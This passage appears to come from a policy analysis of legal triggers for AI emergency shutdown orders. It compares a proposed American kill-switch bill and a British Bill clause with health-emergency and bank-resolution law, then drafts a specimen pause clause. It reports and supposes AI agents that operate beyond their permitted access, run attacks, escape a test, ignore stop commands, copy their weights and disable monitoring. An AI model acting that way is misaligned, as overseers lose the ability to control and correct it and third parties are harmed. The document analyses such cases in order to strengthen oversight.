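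At the current pace, 15 days makes little difference. If the model in the incident could do 27-hour tasks, the newest model 15 days later could do 30-hour tasks, and METR's measurements cannot reliably tell those apart. At ten times the pace, the newest model could do 70-hour tasks, and officials would be reading about a system well behind the company's latest. These figures describe progress from one model to the next, and the model in the report would not normally improve by itself while officials waited.

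The speed at which agents act is the more urgent problem today. At the rate of the July attack, OpenAI's agents could take more than 100,000 actions in the 15 days a company has to report an incident. Those 15 days start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. If they had started with OpenAI's security alert on 19 July, the report would have been due on 3 August, three weeks after the agents lost access to Hugging Face. The government can issue an order before it receives a report, but it may not know there is anything to stop.

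Legal definitions can also fall behind AI progress. The American bill requires annual updates, but at the current pace the time horizon would grow about tenfold between them. The British Bill would let ministers take up to five years between reports on how the law is working. PauseAI UK objected in January 2026 that this was too slow, citing evidence from the AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks AI can do alone was doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would increase about 180-fold in five years.

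### Would companies know what the law requires?

A company should be able to tell in advance what the law requires of it. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand or that invites arbitrary enforcement. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK, a law that restricts rights must be precise enough for people to foresee its consequences. Phrases such as "high-stakes context" and "a goal intended by the developer" leave a lot of room for argument.

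A vague trigger is easier to defend for a shutdown order than for a duty to report, because the order itself tells the company what to do. The American bill punishes companies for disobeying an order, not for having had the incident. Under the duty to report, a company has to decide for itself whether an incident has happened, and could be fined up to $2 million for each day it fails to report one.

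American courts tolerate more uncertainty when a law regulates businesses and imposes fines instead of prison. The bill also excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days, and makes good faith a factor in setting the fine. But in 2012 the Supreme Court threw out findings of indecency against two television networks because the regulator had not given them fair notice that brief swearing and nudity would break its rules. An AI company fined for failing to recognise an unintended goal could make a similar argument. NC12, by contrast, would make it a crime to break its rules on shutdown equipment and drills. Those rules would be set in later regulations, so Parliament would create the offence before companies could read exactly what it covered.

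### Too much discretion, and the danger of political misuse

Vague words also give officials more freedom to decide when to act. Smith objects that the British government's own clause would give ministers "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies and order tests. The usual reply is that nobody can list every emergency in advance. A council, for example, can close a "dangerous" building without a statute listing every defect that counts. But surveyors largely agree on what makes a wall unsafe, so a judge can compare the council's decision with normal professional practice. AI has no equivalent standard yet, so a judge would have little to compare the minister's decision with.

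A government could also use a shutdown power against a company it disliked, or to help a competitor. The American bill adds to this risk by requiring companies to be able to suspend any account or user that Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the system's terms of service. An emergency order can require them to do it, so an official could try to cut off a newspaper or a political campaign. The bill allows an order only after an incident, and the order must be proportionate to it. But if disobedience by an AI system is common and the definition covers most of it, an official who wants to issue an order can probably find an incident that qualifies.

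The bill's safeguards only partly meet this objection. The president appoints the Secretary of Homeland Security and the two officials the Secretary must consult, and can dismiss all three. An appeals court can review the order, but the shutdown continues during the review. Homeland Security must explain its decision to Congress, but the bill exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws. The exemption protects trade secrets and security details, but makes it harder for journalists to check whether the incident was real.

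Supporters can reply that governments already have powers with weaker limits. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without having to show that any incident had occurred. A new law with a clear trigger would at least let courts examine whether its conditions had been met. This is a good argument for a precise definition, but the new power would not replace the old ones, so an official who could not meet the conditions of the AI Kill Switch Act could still try export controls.

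### Harm to people who depend on the system

A shutdown, or even a more limited order, can hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. In June, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's models only for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call. The department lifted the controls later that month.

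Governments increasingly depend on these models too. Narayan told MPs that two British pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in 18 departments' software. Smith mentions that OpenAI's tools helped discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. If a minister shut down a model during a cyberattack, the defenders might lose their best tool while the attackers kept using a different one.

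Officials may not feel able to choose a shutdown if a hospital or water company has no other way to operate, even though leaving a dangerous system running can be worse. PauseAI UK calls this a perverse incentive, because an organisation with no backup has a reason to keep using a compromised system. The group considers it the most important weakness in the British Bill.

The American bill directs Homeland Security to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing general rules. It does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. An order could meet that test and still cause more harm than the incident.

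## How could a workable trigger be drafted?

Other fields have emergency powers for events that are hard to define and dangerous to wait for. AI law can borrow their procedural rules about what evidence counts, who decides, how sure they must be and how long an order lasts, but not a ready-made definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues looked for one in other industries and found that the phrase can refer to a car swerving off its intended path, a stranger reading private data or an infection spreading unchecked.

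### Public health: report early, declare later

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, separate the duty to report an event from the power to declare an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act uses one definition, the "covered incident", for both reporting and shutdown. If that definition is broad enough to produce early reports, it may be too broad for a shutdown, but narrowing it enough for a shutdown will make the reports come too late.

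Governments use a flow chart called the decision instrument to decide what to report. The amended version in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) lists four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, for which even a single unusual case must be reported. For cholera, Ebola and several other diseases, and for any other event of possible international concern, even one with an unknown cause, officials must answer four questions. These are whether the event seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread internationally, and whether it is likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours.

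*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the four questions on 175 past outbreaks and other disease events. An investigator answered them using only what people knew at the time, and three experts then judged with hindsight which events had mattered internationally. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events that had mattered, but also 80 of the 129 that had not, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged events were false alarms.

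The investigator's answers matched the experts' judgement least often on the vaguest questions, with 50% agreement on seriousness and 58% on unusualness. Agreement was 81% on international spread and 96% on travel and trade restrictions, although the last figure may be high partly because few outbreaks lead to restrictions. An AI law that depended on whether an incident was "serious" or "unusual" would probably have the same problem. It is much easier to judge whether a model's weights have left the company's servers.

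Edelstein and colleagues still consider the instrument adequate, because missing a real emergency is worse than investigating a false alarm. They add that false alarms could become a problem if countries reported many more events. A large AI laboratory could quickly reach that volume of reports.

The people who apply a test also need to be able to report the result without waiting for approval. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) surveyed the national offices that report to WHO. Of the 133 that responded, 95% found the instrument usually or always useful and 89% thought the 24-hour deadline reasonable, but 40% needed clearance from two or three other people or offices before reporting, which caused delays. An AI company could have the same problem if its engineers needed permission from lawyers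 and executives before reporting an incident, so a law might let a designated safety officer report directly.

The power to declare an emergency belongs to WHO's Director-General, and since the 2024 amendments it has had two levels. The lower is a "public health emergency of international concern". The higher is a "pandemic emergency", which requires all of the following:

- The disease has spread widely within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
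- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and coordinated international action.

The words "at high risk" let the Director-General act on a forecast, while the number of conditions keeps a frightening but local outbreak from qualifying. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General declared the lower level on 17 May for an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, and found that it did not meet the criteria for the higher one.

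According to WHO (2026), no Director-General had previously made such a declaration before convening the expert committee. The regulations allowed this because the affected countries had been consulted. If a country disagrees and the disagreement isn't resolved within 48 hours, the committee must be involved before the decision. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) followed on 22 May, with temporary recommendations for governments. WHO reported that after a second meeting on 18 August, the Director-General kept the emergency in place and issued updated recommendations.

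These recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and the emergency ends when the event no longer meets the definition. The AI Kill Switch Act has neither rule. But WHO can only advise governments, so a mistaken declaration does less direct damage than a mistaken order to shut down a data centre. The tolerance for false alarms is therefore better suited to AI incident reports than to shutdown orders.

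### Banking: acting on a forecast

A bank can collapse within days once its depositors panic, so European law lets officials intervene before it runs out of money. They can sell the bank, split it up or make its investors absorb the losses, a process known as resolution. *Title IV Resolution*, part of the EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, sets three conditions for doing this. The bank must be "failing or likely to fail", there must be no reasonable prospect that a private rescue or ordinary supervisory step would prevent the failure in time, and resolution must be necessary in the public interest.

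A bank is failing or likely to fail if it has broken its licence conditions badly enough to lose the licence, owes more than it owns, cannot pay its debts or, with some exceptions, needs exceptional public support. Officials can also act before any of the first three happens if "objective elements" show that it will happen "in the near future".

In June 2017, for example, the European Central Bank found that Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that was losing deposits fast, would soon be unable to pay its debts. The EU's resolution board applied the same test under a parallel regulation and sold the bank overnight to Santander for one euro. Investors sued, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2022. Judges can therefore review a forecast, though in this case they ruled about five years after an irreversible sale.

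Once officials have found that a bank is failing or likely to fail, the directive also lets them suspend many of its payments while they decide whether resolution is in the public interest and how to carry it out. The suspension must end by midnight on the business day after they announce it. An AI law could similarly allow a brief pause while officials find out whether they need a longer shutdown.

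The paper *Failing or likely to fail* argues that the test's broad wording creates "destructive ambiguity" and legal uncertainty. In 2015, the European Banking Authority issued its *Guidelines on failing or likely to fail* to try to make the test's use more consistent. The guidelines list warning signs but leave the decision to officials, because nobody can foresee every kind of crisis.

Bank regulators receive regular accounts from banks and broadly agree on how to measure capital and debts. There is no comparable measure for telling whether an AI company is about to lose control of a model. "Likely to lose control" would therefore be a much vaguer trigger than "likely to fail" is for banks, unless the law also specified what evidence to look for.

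### Products that keep learning

Product regulators, by contrast, need to know whether software that retrains itself after approval is still the product they approved. Checking every update would make learning impractical, but the original approval would become meaningless if no updates were checked.

Under the EU AI Act, a company must complete a conformity assessment before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. The assessment checks that the system meets the legal requirements, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after a substantial modification. But if the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the company determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. In many cases the company carries out the assessment itself, so it can also set the range of permitted changes without outside approval.

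In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to authorise planned changes to medical devices in advance, through "predetermined change control plans". For AI software, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will make and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

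Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, provided each version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that finds 92% can go straight to hospitals, but one that finds 85%, or that starts diagnosing tumours, is outside the plan.

Under this approach, an official only has to compare the system with the plan. This avoids several of the hardest questions about AI that learns, such as whether the system or a person chose the goal, the data or the test, and whether an ability was already hidden in the weights. Part of the comparison can be automated, because a fingerprint would reveal weights that match no approved version.

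A plan for a general-purpose model is much harder to write than one for a stroke detector, which performs one task, because nobody can list everything a chatbot might learn to do. The plan could instead limit what the model may connect to and how well it may score on tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, but it would still miss any ability that nobody had thought to test.

### The main drafting choices

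A trigger could be drafted as a list of signs or as a general standard. A list is quick to apply but soon becomes outdated. A general standard can cover events that nobody foresaw, though people may dispute whether it has been met. The health regulations combine the two by requiring automatic reporting of a few diseases and using general questions to decide whether to report anything else. An AI law could likewise treat a few events, such as a system continuing after a command to stop, as automatic warning signs and apply a general standard to failures that nobody has seen before.

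**A fixed threshold or one that regulators can update.** Numbers are useful for deciding which companies a law covers. Cavello and colleagues mention the EU's Digital Services Act, which classes online platforms as very large if they have 45 million monthly users. That figure is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the European Commission can adjust it as the population changes. AI abilities change much faster than population. In the resolution adopting the *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the World Health Assembly told the Director-General to review regularly how WHO assesses risk. A legislature could likewise fix the conditions for an order in the statute and expressly let a regulator update the tests and warning signs.

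A trigger could depend on one decision-maker or require confirmation by experts. A committee may be too slow in the first hours, but a single minister may be wrong or have political motives. One possible compromise, drawing on the Ebola declaration, is to let one person act at once and have experts review the decision within days. The experts would need to be independent of both the minister and the company, which could be difficult because so many specialists work for AI companies.

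**One power or graded steps.** If a full shutdown is the only option, officials may use it too readily or be afraid to use it. They could instead start by requiring the company to preserve its records, then order a brief pause, then a longer shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology is working on "escalation pathways" of this kind for systems that can modify their own behaviour. Each step can have its own standard of proof, since some mistakes are much more serious than others.

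### How sure should officials be?

Let p be the probability that an emergency is real. C_wrong is the cost of acting when it isn't, and C_missed is the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Acting is therefore worthwhile when:

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If a mistaken pause does 2 units of harm and a missed emergency does 100, the threshold is 2 ÷ 102, or about 2%. At exactly that level, officials would order about 50 mistaken pauses for every justified one. Together, the 50 mistaken pauses would do 100 units of harm, as much as the emergency that the justified pause prevented.

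The formula assumes that the order would prevent all the harm. If copies of the system are also running abroad, an order might prevent only a tenth of the harm. C_missed then falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold rises to about 17%.

It also explains why deletion needs far stronger evidence than a pause. A company can restart a paused model, but deleting the only copy of the weights destroys the company's investment and the investigators' evidence. Deletion also prevents little extra harm once the system is off and the weights are in secure storage. These made-up figures illustrate the difference:

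| Step | Cost if mistaken | Harm it would prevent | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for 72 hours | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Shut down for 30 days | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Delete the weights of a system that is already off | 100 | 10 | 91% |

In the earlier example of an automatic alarm, about 2% of alarms were real when one test raised them, and 63% were real when a second, independent test also raised the alarm. At those rates, one alarm would roughly justify a pause, and two would justify a month's shutdown but not deletion.

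All of these costs are open to dispute, and p would usually be a guess. Nobody has measured the harm from losing control of an advanced AI system, and anyone who assigns it a large enough value can justify almost any order. If C_missed is 100,000 instead of 100, a 0.002% chance is enough for a pause. A pause that cuts off a hospital could have a cost far above 2, and the patients would bear much of the harm. The formula also leaves out the damage from repeated false alarms, which lead companies and the public to stop taking the warnings seriously.

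A statute can therefore use familiar legal standards in the same order, and should not include the formula or a percentage. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" could be enough for a brief pause. A longer shutdown would require proof that the conditions are more likely than not met, and deletion would require near certainty after a full hearing.

### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any bill. It assumes that a separate law requires large AI developers to agree on an approved range with a regulator and report when a system leaves it.

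> 1. The minister may order an operator to pause an AI system for up to 72 hours if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that:
>    - (a) the system has changed or acted outside its approved range;
>    - (b) the operator has not shown, within two hours of being asked, that named people can direct, correct and stop the system in time to prevent serious harm; and
>    - (c) there is a credible risk that the system will cause serious harm if it keeps running.
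> 2. "System" means a model together with its scaffold, tools and saved notes, whether or not the operator has released it.
> 3. "Approved range" means the limits on the system's weights, scaffold, tools, notes, permissions and measured abilities that the regulator accepted in advance. A change outside those limits counts whether a person or an AI system made it.
> 4. "Serious harm" means death, serious injury or major disruption to an essential service.
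> 5. If the system ignores a command to stop, copies its weights without permission or disables its monitoring, the minister may presume that (a) and (b) are met.
> 6. Conduct during structured testing does not count unless its effects reach beyond the test environment.
> 7. The operator must preserve the weights and records. The order must disrupt the people who depend on the system as little as possible.
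> 8. The operator may challenge the order in court at once, but must obey it in the meantime.
> 9. The order expires after 72 hours unless a court, after hearing from independent experts, finds that (a), (b) and (c) are more likely than not to be met. The court may then extend it by up to 30 days at a time.
> 10. The regulator must review the warning signs in subsection 5 every six months and may add to them. The legislature may reject an addition.

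The clause requires the operator to show that it has control, because the operator holds most of the evidence. The operator could show this by stopping one copy of the system, restoring an earlier version and producing records of who was supervising it. The words "in time" cover failures like OpenAI's in July 2026, when the company could probably have stopped its agents but did not know it needed to.

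This is hard on a company with a safe system but poor records, which could face a pause because it took three hours to find the right engineer. The 72-hour limit reduces the damage, and the minister would also need reasonable grounds to suspect a credible risk of serious harm. But that is a low standard, because both "suspect" and "credible risk" allow for doubt. A minister who disliked a company might find it easy to meet, at least until the order reached a court.

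### Running the clause on the six cases

| Case | Outside the approved range? | Has the operator failed to show control? | Credible risk of serious harm? | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes its successor and people approve it | No, if the regulator accepted the new model | No | No | No |
| Agent upgrades its own scaffold | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent learns to break into hospitals | Yes, if the range limits hacking ability | Possibly, because it could act within minutes | Yes | Possibly |
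| Ability discovered months after training | Yes, if the range limits hacking ability | No, because the company can withdraw the model | Yes | No |
| Model escapes from a test | Yes | Yes, if nobody was following what it did | Yes | Yes |
| Company automates all its research | Only if the range requires human review or limits the new model's abilities | Yes, if the staff can no longer correct it | Disputed | Possibly |

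The clause produces sensible results when managers approve a successor and when the billing agent improves its memory. The billing agent's change would have to be reported, but nobody would have to switch the agent off.

The clause does not cover the model that can find flaws in power-grid software. The company still controls the model, so the minister cannot order a pause, even though criminals might already be using the prompt. The danger comes from the model's users, so officials would need a separate power to restrict access, like the export controls the Commerce Department used in June. Removing the loss-of-control requirement would close the gap, but it would also turn the clause into a general power over dangerous software.

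The clause has a different weakness in the case of the hospital agent, whose notes would put it outside its range only if somebody tested what they enabled it to do. Without such a test, the minister would have no reason to ask the operator anything, and the clause would be no better than NC12 until the agent broke in.

The clause covers the model that escaped from a test, but it might not have stopped the real attack in July, because OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until the attack was over. The reporting duty might have helped more. The OpenAI team that noticed supposedly offline agents using the internet in late May would have had a clear breach to report, without first having to decide whether it had lost control. The report would have warned officials well before the attack, although they might not have seen enough risk to order a pause.

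The result for the automated laboratory depends on the range the regulator had agreed to. A company could ask for a range wide enough to cover any improvement in its models, and a regulator with few experts of its own might accept it. Even with a narrow range, the parties would argue about whether a very capable model that had done nothing wrong posed a credible risk of serious harm. The company's experts would know the system far better than the government's, and the court would have 72 hours to decide.
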